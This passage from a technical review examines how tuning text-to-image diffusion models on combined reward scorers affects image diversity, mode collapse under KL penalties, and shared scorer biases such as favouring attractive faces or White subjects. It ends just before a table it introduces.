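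A soup of only the ICT and HP copies gave a similarly odd result. It won 83.21% of comparisons on HPS, although those copies won just 48.71% and 57.29% on their own.

Human judges also preferred the full method. It won 79.57% of comparisons against the 2:3:2:3 weighted sum (the source of the paper's "near 80%" claim), 76.34% against the untuned generator, and 61.29% against the generator trained on HP alone. Ba and colleagues also tried the method with ReFL, the gradient method introduced with ImageReward, where JDR on all four scorers was 13.54%, compared with 9.24% for a weighted sum.

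### A spread of trade-offs is different from variety

A developer who wants a range of trade-offs between scorers can use several generators or one adjustable generator. Rewarded soups produce a separate generator for each mixture, while a weighted sum needs a new training run for each set of weights. MIRO can in principle cover the range with a single generator, because it takes the requested scores as an input. Parrot, CaPO, BalancedDPO, POCA and Pareto-guided optimal transport each produce one generator without such a control, so any spread along the Pareto front must come from differences among that generator's images.

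Ba and colleagues plotted this spread for 50 images per prompt, and Fan and colleagues counted how many images on a pooled front came from each method. Both analyses use scores, so they don't show how varied the images look. Fifty images with the same composition can spread out along a front even if they differ only in saturation, and fifty quite different pictures can have nearly the same scores.

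The experiments on CaPO, BalancedDPO, POCA and Pareto-guided optimal transport did not measure diversity, and neither did the soup comparisons. Tamboli and colleagues came closest. They showed images from five random seeds for several prompts and described the variation as significant. Dufour and colleagues say that tuning on a single reward reduces diversity, but they claim leading results on benchmarks that measure composition and preference, not diversity.

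## Would an ensemble without errors still reduce diversity?

An ensemble without errors would probably still reduce diversity. Even if every scorer predicted people's average preferences perfectly, leaving no errors to exploit, the ensemble would still give each image one score, and training would favour the images with the highest scores. Removing errors changes which images those are, but it doesn't reward the generator for making many kinds of them. How much variety survives depends largely on the strength of the KL penalty relative to the score differences between good images.

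### The maximum without a KL penalty

The expected reward is the average score of the images the generator makes. An average can't exceed the highest score, and it reaches that score only if every image does. Without a KL penalty, the generator therefore maximizes its reward by producing only the top-scoring image for each prompt.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove this formally. They choose a probability p(x) for every image x to maximize the expected reward, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. With a multiplier c for that constraint, the objective becomes

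∫ p(x)·(r(x) − c) dx + c

If any image scored above c, raising its probability would increase the objective without limit, so c must be at least as high as every score. Images that score below c get zero probability. If c were above every score, all images would get zero and the probabilities couldn't add up to one. So c equals the highest score, and only images with that score can have nonzero probability.

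Jena and colleagues call this the inevitability of reward hacking, but their proof is about collapse. No step of the proof relies on an error in r, so the result also holds for a perfect scorer. They make this point against DRaFT's developers, who had blamed deficiencies in the rewards. DRaFT's developers randomly switched off parts of the scorer, in some runs more than 95% of it, and the generator still collapsed. Averaging over all the random versions gives another reward, so the same proof applies.

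That argument also applies to ensembles, because the average, the minimum and the uncertainty-penalized reward each combine an image's scores into one number. Picking a scorer at random for each update amounts to using the average. Rewards normalized within a group depend on the other images, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them, but normalization doesn't reward an image for differing from the others either.

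The proof assumes that the generator can represent any distribution, which a real network can't, and that only one image gets the highest reward. If several images tie, any mixture of them is optimal. Exact ties are rare with preference scorers but common with the GenEval reward, which gives every fully correct image the same score.

### How training moves towards one style

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the path to this maximum for a generator whose images fall into K styles. Style k makes up a share w_k of the output and has an average reward r̄_k. Its share then changes at the rate

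dw_k/dt = w_k·(r̄_k − average reward over all styles)

The shares of styles that score above average grow and the rest shrink, until only the style with the highest average reward is left. The derivation assumes that there is no KL penalty and that the styles and their average rewards stay fixed while their shares change. In a real network, however, one update alters many styles at once.

The solution to the equation is that w_k(t) is proportional to w_k(0)·exp(r̄_k·t), which has the same form as the KL-regularized optimum with β = 1/t. So in this idealized model, stopping unpenalized training at time t gives exactly the mix of styles that is optimal under a KL penalty of strength 1/t.

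Under this equation, two styles with equal rewards keep their original proportions, but actual training may not preserve them. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses language models that can give several kinds of correct answer, all earning the same reward. In its idealized model without a KL penalty, the kind that is most common at the start eventually replaces all the others.

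*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a toy navigation task. The reward had four equally high peaks, and GRPO ended with all of its output at one of them, although dividing the output among all four would have earned the same reward if it clustered as tightly around each peak.

### Two styles under a KL penalty

A KL penalty rules out total collapse in theory, but *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) argues that the usual settings still favour near-total collapse. At the optimum, a difference in reward between two outputs multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(difference/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. In the paper's example, a difference of 0.1 with β = 0.001 makes one output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely before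 training.

To take an example with milder numbers, suppose the reference model makes photographs and watercolours equally often for the prompt "a fox in the snow", and photographs score 0.2 higher. The last column shows the percentage of the possible gain in expected reward that the optimum achieves, where 100% means making only photographs.

| β | Photographs | Watercolours | Share of possible reward gain |
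|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 76% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 96% |

A gap of 0.2 can arise without any error. If 55% of people prefer the photograph, a perfect scorer trained with the preference loss gives it a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), which is 0.2. With β = 0.05, a 55–45 split among people becomes a 98–2 split among images. Only β = 1 would reproduce the original split.

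GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that when two outputs have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A style that was rare before tuning therefore stays rare, even if people like it as much as a common one. The researchers count this as a failure because they want every high-reward output to be likely. It isn't collapse in the sense used here, since the generator loses no variety among those outputs.

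This analysis assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, and the experiments use language and chemistry models. A real network might do worse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can't represent the ideal mix, only approximate it. When β is small, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the reference model, so the best mix the model can represent tends to be narrow.

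### When two scorers disagree about style

Suppose a second scorer rates watercolours 0.2 higher than photographs, so the photograph scores (0.2, 0) and the watercolour (0, 0.2). Both now average 0.1, and the optimum is an even split at every β. Combining scorers can therefore preserve variety when their differences cancel out, but the cancellation has to be fairly exact. If the second scorer rates watercolours only 0.1 higher, the average is still 0.05 higher for photographs, and they make up 73% of the output at β = 0.05.

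If both scorers prefer photographs by 0.2, averaging them changes nothing, and photographs still make up 98% of the images. Adding the scores instead raises that share to 99.97%, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β.

In the next example, a third image is a compromise, perhaps a photograph with soft, painterly colours. The reference model makes all three images equally often, and the compromise scores (0.15, 0.15). The next table, also illustrative, gives the optimum at β = 0.05. Its last column is the effective number of images, which equals the Vendi score if the three have nothing in common.

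| Reward | Photograph | Watercolour | Compromise | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.0 |
| First scorer alone | 72% | 1% | 27% | 1.9 |
| Average | 21% | 21% | 58% | 2.7 |
| Minimum | 5% | 5% | 91% | 1.4 |

Averaging the scores keeps more variety than using the first scorer alone, but taking the minimum keeps less. The minimum gives each pure style the lower of its two scores, so both styles get 0 while the compromise gets 0.15. Even a compromise that scored only 0.09 on both scorers would make up 75% of the output under the minimum, compared with 29% under the average.

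A developer who wants every image to satisfy both scorers might be happy with that result. But a worst-case reward chosen to prevent exploitation could make the images more alike whenever the scorers reflect different tastes, though this prediction remains untested.

### Measured diversity

Measurements with single scorers agree with the theory. The loss of diversity that Liu, Li and colleagues measured on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore also appears with HPSv2 and with an older generator. In the table, diversity is the mean DreamSim distance, and rewards are rescaled from 0 to 1.

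| Generator and reward | Diversity: untuned | GRPO | GRPO with KL | Reward: untuned | GRPO | GRPO with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, PickScore | 0.748 | 0.380 | 0.415 | 0.265 | 0.593 | 0.550 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, HPSv2 | 0.748 | 0.425 | 0.434 | 0.302 | 0.541 | 0.596 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.647 | 0.376 | 0.401 | 0.173 | 0.735 | 0.741 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 0.647 | 0.387 | 0.403 | 0.232 | 0.772 | 0.791 |

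Without a penalty, diversity fell by 40% to 49%. The penalty prevented only 3% to 10% of that loss. It lowered the reward in one of the four cases and slightly raised it in the others, so a stronger penalty might not have reduced the reward much.

PickScore and HPSv2 both make errors, so these runs can't show what an error-free scorer would do. The GenEval reward comes closer, because it checks facts such as the number of objects. Bao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *ReNFT*, measured DreamSim distance for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after training on each kind of reward. Flow-GRPO lowered it from 0.242 to 0.122 on PickScore and from 0.339 to 0.176 on GenEval, so about half the diversity disappeared either way. (The two starting values differ because the prompts do, and neither is comparable with the previous table.)

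Some of the loss of diversity on GenEval is welcome, because images with the wrong objects also add to the average distance. But the DiffusionNFT method lowered the distance further, to 0.149, and its images for counting prompts ended up with plain white backgrounds that the prompts didn't ask for. Bao and colleagues call this a shortcut that makes the objects easier to separate and count, which would mean that the detector's errors still played a part. GenEval is therefore not a clean test of a perfect scorer.

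Raising a reward doesn't always make images more alike. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* trains on one reward at a time but optimizes only the starting noise. After 800 steps on PickScore, the diversity of images for each prompt was 101.2% of its original level by LPIPS and 99.5% by DINO. With the aesthetic predictor, the figures were 99.2% and 99.7%. This doesn't contradict the proof, which describes the maximum and not every step towards it. The images probably also changed less than in Flow-GRPO's experiment on a different generator, since training on PickScore raised ImageReward by 0.16 here and by 0.37 there.

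*Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) gives examples of image sets that are both varied and high-scoring. For a prompt about a fairy and an owl, every image in its method's set had an ImageReward of at least 1.73, and the set's mean DreamSim distance was 0.68. The untuned generator's set was more varied, with a distance of 0.81, but its lowest ImageReward was 0.69. Three methods that steer sampling towards high rewards produced sets with minimum ImageRewards of 1.49 to 1.68 and distances of 0.02 to 0.08. These are selected examples, but they show that varied, high-scoring images can exist even when methods that steer towards high rewards don't produce them.

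There is much less evidence on combined rewards. There seems to be no published reward-diversity curve that compares tuning an image generator with one scorer and with several. Shekhawat and colleagues come closest, but they train a language model that rewrites prompts and leave Stable Diffusion v1.4 unchanged. Their first reward is 1 if the image's CLIP similarity to the original prompt exceeds 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Their second multiplies the CLIP similarity by a factor that grows with the aesthetic score, with the same cut-off. The table shows Vendi scores after ordinary GRPO, for prompts from the COCO image collection.

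| Prompt rewriter | Reward | Vendi score, images | Vendi score, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8.60 | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Alignment only | 9.47 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Alignment and aesthetics | 8.76 | 1.01 |
| GPT-2 | Alignment only | 8.76 | 1.03 |
| GPT-2 | Alignment and aesthetics | 9.60 | 1.09 |

Adding the aesthetic score reduced variety with one language model and increased it with the other. In three of the four runs, the rewriter produced effectively a single new prompt each time. The images stayed varied mainly because the unchanged generator started from different noise. The alignment-only reward also produces many ties, so the rewards being compared differ in more than the number of scorers.

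### Can a stronger penalty or early stopping keep the variety?

One reply to the collapse proofs is that developers can train with a penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), on language models, proves that with any positive KL penalty, the optimum gives some probability to everything the reference model can produce, and concludes that the model can't collapse. But a probability as small as one in 10⁴³ would satisfy that proof. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as merely opposing the pressure to collapse, so its strength needs careful tuning.

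A strong enough penalty preserves diversity but sacrifices some reward. In the example with two styles, β = 0.5 keeps a 60–40 split but gives up 80% of the possible gain in reward. The tradeoff is milder when bad images score far below good ones, because a penalty can then remove most of the bad images and leave much of the variety among the good ones. With β = 0.2, an image that scores a full point lower becomes about 150 times less likely relative to a good one, while the two styles stay at 73–27.

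The Flow-GRPO experiments support this reply, since runs with a suitable penalty eventually reached the same reward as runs without one. Liu, Liu and colleagues also report that the penalty isn't equivalent to early stopping, so the match between β and 1/t in the idealized model doesn't carry over to their training runs. Liu, Huang and colleagues left the penalty out of their baseline because it slowed the improvement in quality so much.

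Jena and colleagues measured the trade-off between reward and diversity most thoroughly. They tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL on PickScore and HPSv2 with DRaFT, using eight KL penalty strengths from 0.1 to 50. They generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts and measured how much of the untuned generator's diversity remained. DRaFT without a penalty lost much of that diversity but had a high reward, while the untuned generator had a low one. The penalized runs fell on a curve between these two results.

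Each point on such a curve requires a separate training run, which took 32 GPU-hours here. The best strength also differed between generators. Stable Diffusion XL made good images at a strength of 10, but Stable Diffusion v1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1.

The standard KL penalty may also act at the wrong time. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that the first third of the denoising steps accounts for about 66% of the change in diversity, because those steps settle the overall composition. The penalty divides the difference between the tuned and reference models by the variance of the added noise. That variance is largest early on, so the penalty is weakest in the steps that affect diversity most. This could help explain why it preserved so little diversity in Liu, Li and colleagues' runs.

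Jena and colleagues' method, Annealed Importance Guidance, avoids this problem without further training. It relies on the untuned generator in the early steps and gradually shifts to the tuned one. For both generators, it kept more variety than a KL penalty at the same PickScore reward. The advantage was smaller on HPSv2.

Variety can even be restored after a collapse. Bao and colleagues took a generator that had collapsed under DiffusionNFT and trained it for 50 more steps, partly on images made with help from the untuned generator. This gave a higher DreamSim distance than continuing the original training, at 0.189 versus 0.119 on PickScore and 0.231 versus 0.149 on GenEval.

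The repair lost about 14% of the PickScore gain over the untuned generator and 3% of the GenEval gain, while recovering 57% and 43% of the lost diversity, respectively. These shares are approximate because the researchers sampled the untuned generator with guidance and the tuned ones without it. They report a loss of about 1% of the reward, which is measured against the whole score instead of the gain.

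The downside of a penalty is less clear when rewards are combined. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) tuned a version of FLUX.2 on several rewards at once and found that a penalty of β = 0.001 reduced early exploitation without lowering any of the final rewards. That comparison reports only reward scores, so it doesn't show whether such a weak penalty also kept the images varied.

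## Do scorers trained on similar preferences still push images towards one look?

They probably do, although the scorers are less alike than their similar training suggests. PickScore, HPS and ImageReward were all trained on people's choices between generated images. Researchers have found some of the same biases in several of them, including higher scores for attractive faces and for a clean, polished finish. Averaging the scorers doesn't remove a bias they share. Adding a scorer with a different purpose seems to help more, but the images still lost some variety in the clearest experiment so far.

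### What the common scorers share

Most common scorers build on CLIP, and HPSv2 and PickScore both start from the same large version of it, ViT-H/14. *ReNO* combines these two with a CLIPScore that uses the same architecture and with ImageReward, the only one of the four with a different encoder, BLIP.

The training data overlap as well. According to *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, HPSv2 and ImageReward both take prompts from DiffusionDB, and HPSv2 also uses COCO captions. PickScore's users wrote their own prompts. Most of the training images came from generators that are now old. *HPSv3++* notes that typical scorers were trained on images from models such as Stable Diffusion XL and often misjudge the output of newer ones.

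The instructions to raters differed more, according to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026). Pick-a-Pic tells users to click the image they personally prefer. The HPS instructions mention personal aesthetic appeal, match with the prompt and image quality. ImageReward's instructions mention match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, but not personal taste. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports a corresponding difference in the scores, with ImageReward putting more weight on the prompt and PickScore mostly following aesthetic appeal.

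Whatever the instructions were, each scorer gives an image one score for everybody. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) criticize tuning all generators to one general taste and describe how HPSv3's data collection narrows that taste further. Almost 89% of its annotators were between 18 and 40. To qualify, they had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and training used only pairs on which the annotators' agreement passed a 95% confidence threshold. This removes careless labels but also the pairs on which people's tastes differ.

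### How closely the scorers agree

Nobody seems to have published a table of correlations between PickScore, HPS, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, before or after tuning. The closest evidence is a comparison by Xu and colleagues, who used three scorers to improve the output of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and then measured every result with ImageReward. In one test, each scorer picked the best of 64 images. In the other, they tuned the generator on each scorer with ReFL. One set of prompts came from real users and the other from a multi-task benchmark. The last column shows how often people preferred the result to the untuned generator's image.

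| Method | Scorer used | ImageReward, user prompts | ImageReward, benchmark | Human win rate, user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | None | 0.11 | 0.19 | – |
| Best of 64 | HPS | 0.63 | 0.68 | 67.2% |
| Best of 64 | PickScore | 0.70 | 0.76 | 72.2% |
| Best of 64 | ImageReward | 1.34 | 1.41 | 73.3% |
| ReFL | HPS | 0.47 | 0.46 | 52.9% |
| ReFL | PickScore | 0.46 | 0.49 | 56.9% |
| ReFL | ImageReward | 0.61 | 0.48 | 58.4% |

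The correlations can be roughly estimated from the best-of-64 rows. If two scorers' outputs for one prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation c, selecting the image with the highest first score raises the second score, on average, by c times as much as selecting on the second score directly. Selecting with HPS raised ImageReward by 0.52 on user prompts, and selecting with ImageReward raised it by 1.23, so c is about 0.42. For PickScore and ImageReward, c is about 0.49. On the benchmark prompts, the corresponding estimates are 0.40 and 0.47.

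These correlations are between scores, so they reflect any real quality that both scorers detect as well as any errors they share. If the scorers' errors are equally large and unrelated to true quality, the errors can't correlate more strongly than the scores do. The error correlation on ordinary images from this generator was therefore probably below one half. The scorers' errors are still far from independent, but the scorers aren't near-copies of one another.

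Some of the agreement between scorers reflects quality. People liked the images PickScore selected almost as much as those ImageReward selected, even though ImageReward gave PickScore's selections much lower scores. Much of the extra ImageReward score therefore brought little visible improvement.

Tuning gave different results. On user prompts, tuning on HPS raised ImageReward scores 74% as much as tuning on ImageReward itself, and tuning on PickScore raised them 71% as much. On the benchmark, tuning on PickScore led to slightly higher ImageReward scores than tuning on ImageReward did. These percentages aren't correlations, because ReFL changes the generator's general style and the three runs may not have been equally strong. But they are consistent with the idea that tuning mostly changes images in ways the scorers all favor, while selection also reflects each scorer's peculiarities.

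### How the scorers change the people in the pictures

Researchers can look for shared biases more directly in faces, by checking what changes when a score goes up. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues did this in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), using ReNO to optimize images' starting noise. For neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", they searched for starting noise that produced a person of a particular race and gender. They then optimized that noise for one scorer at a time and classified the person in the resulting image.

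The table shows the share of each starting group that the classifier labelled White afterwards, averaged over three generators. The control reward favours fine detail and uses no training data.

| Reward | Asian at the start | Black at the start | Latino at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% |
| ImageReward | 83.7% | 80.5% | 64.1% |
| CLIP | 40.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% |
| PickScore | 30.6% | 8.0% | 24.4% |
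| Aesthetic predictor | 15.6% | 5.7% | 38.5% |
| Control | 15.0% | 10.4% | 33.3% |

HPS and ImageReward both made most of the people in the images White, while PickScore and the aesthetic predictor stayed close to the control on average. HPS and ImageReward shared this bias even though they use different encoders and HPS has the same encoder as PickScore. The preference data may matter more than the network, since the two biased scorers share a source of prompts, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

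When Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched sets of images that differed mainly in race and gender, HPS and ImageReward both ranked images of White people highest, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest". Averaging the two scores would keep almost all of this bias.

Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual more than optimizing for any other scorer did, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Mixing PickScore with the other scorers might reduce this problem.

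More of the scorers share a bias towards attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues took 100 face images and used an editing model to vary 40 attributes one at a time, which gave 16,000 images. They correlated the strength of each edit with the scores. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of any attribute for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). For ImageReward, its correlation was 0.30, and three other attributes had stronger ones. CLIP and the aesthetic predictor, neither of which learned from choices between generated images, showed no such pattern.

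So the bias persisted when HPSv3 replaced CLIP with a much newer vision-language model, and CLIP itself didn't have it, which suggests that the bias comes from the raters. In a study with 47 participants, Mannering and colleagues found that people ranked images higher when they found the faces more attractive, even when both images were real photographs. The effect was weaker when the instructions asked about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference, which could explain why ImageReward has less of this bias.

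Because of this bias, optimization can produce images that don't match the prompt. Given "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α made faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Twenty steps of ReNO on HPSv2.1 raised that average to 0.87 and the HPSv2.1 score from 0.284 to 0.348. Tuning a generator's weights had a similar effect in two smaller tests, one on HPSv2.1 and one on PickScore, making the faces more attractive, younger and more feminine.

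Scorers differ in other biases, some of which may be artefacts of the test. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in 210 photographs of real faces. Picking the highest-scoring of four candidates shifted skin tone slightly lighter with HPSv2 and slightly darker with PickScore, so averaging the two scores would partly cancel the shifts. The shifts for ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor weren't statistically significant.

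On generated faces, by contrast, the aesthetic predictor had seemed to strongly favour darker skin, but the effect disappeared on real photographs. Abdel Magid and colleagues also used generated images, so their results warrant some caution too. But Xu stresses that changing skin lightness is not the same as changing apparent race, and that the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

### Preference mode collapse

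The experiments on faces optimize one scorer at a time. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, compare a single scorer with a combination and measure variety with each. They call a generator's convergence on a narrow range of high-scoring images "preference mode collapse" and blame it on biases in the scorer, whereas the argument in the previous section implies that even a perfect scorer would cause some of it.

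Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

- **Identity:** The prompts ask for portraits of people of different ages, ethnicities and features. A face-recognition network measures how similar the faces are, so a lower score is better.
- **Style:** The prompts name one of 27 art styles. The score estimates how much of the stylistic range of a collection of real paintings the generated images cover.
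- **Layout:** The prompts ask for a number of objects. A detector finds the objects, and the score is higher when their positions differ between images for the same prompt.
- **Tone:** The prompts ask for particular levels of brightness, contrast or saturation. The score adds up the spread of all three.

Only the layout score compares images for the same prompt. The other three mostly test whether the generator still produces different images for different prompts. A low style score may therefore mean that the generator ignores the word "Cubism", which is a failure to follow the prompt as well as a loss of variety.

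Chen and colleagues trained FLUX with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO for 300 steps each, once on HPS-v2.1 alone and once on HPS-v2.1 with CLIPScore. The last column shows the HPS-v2.1 score each generator reached.

| Reward | Method | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone | HPS-v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untuned FLUX | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| HPS | DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
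| HPS | Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| HPS and CLIPScore | DanceGRPO | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 | 0.333 |
| HPS and CLIPScore | Flow-GRPO | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 | 0.343 |
| Corrected HPS | DanceGRPO | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 | 0.319 |
| Corrected HPS | D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |

Training on HPS alone lowered all four variety scores. With Flow-GRPO, style coverage fell by three quarters. Adding CLIPScore reduced the collapse but did not prevent it. Face variety returned to its original level or slightly above it, but the other three scores stayed below those of untuned FLUX, and with DanceGRPO the style score was even lower than with HPS alone.

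Part of the improvement probably came from optimizing HPS less. With DanceGRPO, adding CLIPScore cut the HPS gain to 45% of its earlier size and the losses in layout and tone to 53% and 43%, so stopping the HPS run early might have worked about as well. With Flow-GRPO, the HPS gain fell to 58%, but the losses in style, layout and tone fell further, to between 33% and 38%, so CLIPScore seems to have preserved some variety beyond the effect of optimizing HPS less. DivGenBench is also the kind of test on which CLIPScore should help most, because CLIPScore rewards images that match their prompts, and most of these prompts specify the variety the images should show.

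The last two rows use the researchers' own remedy, D²-Align, which corrects the scorer instead of adding another. HPS-v2.1 compares an image's embedding with the prompt's. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of an over-glossy image, which suggested that a suitable shift of the prompt's embedding could offset the scorer's bias. They learn this shift, b, in a first stage, with the generator frozen. From the prompt embedding e they form two shifted versions, e₊ and e₋, by adding and subtracting b and rescaling. The corrected embedding is

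ẽ = e₋ + ω·(e₊ − e₋)

With ω = 1.5, and ignoring the rescaling, this equals e + 2b. The first stage chooses b to maximize the scores of the frozen generator's images. In the second stage, b stays fixed and the generator trains on the corrected score. This preserves variety, plausibly because ordinary images already score well after the correction, so the generator gains less by moving towards the glossy look.

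D²-Align and the combined Flow-GRPO run both reached an HPS score of 0.343, allowing a rare comparison of variety at the same reward. D²-Align kept much more variety, with a style score of 0.253 against 0.133 and a tone score of 0.412 against 0.316. But the training methods differ, and with D²-Align's correction, DanceGRPO raised the HPS score only to 0.319, so some of the preserved variety may come from weaker optimization for the reward.

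In the same study, 20 people looked at 80 sets of images and chose which of five generators best showed the requested variety. Random choices would give each generator 20%. For tone, people chose untuned FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose FLUX 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. People can therefore see the loss of variety, so it isn't only an effect of the chosen metrics.

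### The polished look

Developers have complained about an "AI look". According to Guo and colleagues, the FLUX Krea team found systematic biases in popular aesthetic scorers and argued that averaging many people's tastes produces a compromise that satisfies nobody. The team tuned a rawer version of FLUX to its own taste.

Guo and colleagues tested how well several generators could depart from the polished look when prompted to. In one test, they specified a facial emotion in 30 otherwise neutral prompts and used BLIP to rate how clearly the face showed it. DanceFLUX is FLUX after DanceGRPO training on HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore.

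| Generator | Angry | Fearful | Sad | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| DanceFLUX | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| FLUX Krea | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

DanceFLUX became better at happy faces and worse at all other expressions, even though its reward included a scorer for how well images matched the prompt. FLUX Krea didn't have this problem, but it had a different starting point, so the comparison isn't clean. A single team's taste could also produce its own uniform look.

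The same researchers wrote 300 prompts asking for things raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting or clashing colours, and tested whether each scorer could pick which of two images fitted the prompt better. BLIP was right 97% of the time and CLIP 91%, compared with 85% for PickScore, 76% for ImageReward, 57% for HPSv2.1 and 38% for HPSv3. The encoders can evidently detect the requested effects, so preference training must cause the scorers to mark them down.

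A different explanation for uniform images starts from the encoders themselves. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, introduced the ICT and HP scorers that some of them later used in Pareto-guided optimal transport. They argue that CLIP and BLIP mark down richly detailed images because a picture contains much more than its prompt mentions. They divide the information in an image v into the part it shares with the text t, I(v;t), and the rest, I(v|t), and approximate the CLIP score as

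I(v;t) / √(I(t)·(I(v;t) + I(v|t)))

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain image shares 3 of them and adds 1 of its own, so it scores 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. A richer image shares 3.5 and adds 5.5, so it scores 3.5/√(4 × 9) = 0.58, even though it covers more of the prompt. Training on such a score rewards a generator for leaving out backgrounds, textures and atmosphere that the prompt doesn't mention, and images without them have fewer ways to differ.

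The formula is more an analogy than a derivation, since CLIP computes the angle between two embeddings, not a ratio of information. To test the idea, Ba and colleagues used a language model to enrich 360,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts and made new images from them with recent generators. They then measured how often each scorer rated the new image above the one a Pick-a-Pic user had preferred. CLIP did so 52.8% of the time and ImageReward 58.0%, close to chance. The rates for HPSv2 and PickScore were 71.6% and 75.4%.

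The results support the argument when the scorer is CLIP or ImageReward, but much less when it is HPSv2 or PickScore, which usually gave the detailed image the higher score. The test also assumes, without asking people, that every new image is better. Ba and colleagues' scorers, ICT and HP, scored 100% on it, perhaps because they had learned to recognize the newer generators.

Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP alone reduced the visual detail in its images, as measured by how well they compress, and lowered their aesthetic score from 6.29 to 5.18. Adding CLIPScore to counter the glossy HPS look may therefore also remove some detail.

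### Would newer scorers make different mistakes?

Scorers built on vision-language models are the most promising candidates for an ensemble whose members make different errors. They can follow long prompts more closely than CLIP, and their training data cover more kinds of images. HPSv3, for example, was trained on real photographs as well as generated pictures. UnifiedReward did somewhat better than HPS at recognizing the broken objects in Hong and colleagues' test.

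HPSv3++ has separate labels for how well an image matches the prompt and how good it looks, so an attractive image needn't win on both. Its raters also compared images from one recent generator, Qwen-Image, rather than from generators of very different quality. This is closer to tuning, where the scorer has to rank images from a single generator.

But HPSv3++ isn't independent of HPSv3. Its training starts from a version of HPSv3, which also helped to filter the new data. The developers discarded a human judgement when both HPSv3 and a general vision-language model disagreed with it. This cut the data on how well images match the prompt from 145,000 to 95,000 pairs, and the data on looks from 164,000 to 117,000. Many of the removed labels were probably mistakes, but others may have reflected unusual tastes that would have made the new scorer differ more from HPSv3.

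The tests with attractive faces and unpolished images also show that a new backbone doesn't remove old preferences. HPSv3 is more accurate than its predecessors on ordinary preference pairs, yet it did worst on the prompts for deliberately unattractive images. If most people like polished images, a scorer that predicts the majority's choice more accurately will reward polish more consistently.

How much this matters depends on the generator. Mannering and colleagues found correlations of only 0.07 to 0.19 between attractiveness and the scores of four preference scorers on images from FLUX.2, and 0.17 to 0.33 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Such weak correlations hardly affect a comparison between two images, but they affect training more, because a small but consistent advantage can influence thousands of updates.

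### Why the usual check can miss the problem

Researchers commonly judge a tuned generator with popular scorers they didn't train it on. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses PickScore, HPSv3 and ImageReward. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) uses PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, an aesthetic predictor and a separate measure of image quality.

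If the training scorer and the held-out scorer favor the same look, both scores rise when the images move towards it. Suppose a change lowers true quality by 0.3 points but adds a gloss that both scorers reward with 1 point. Both scores rise by 0.7 points, even though the images are slightly worse.

The table shows a real example from Chen and colleagues' results. It compares untuned FLUX with the Flow-GRPO run trained on HPS alone, which lost three quarters of its style coverage.

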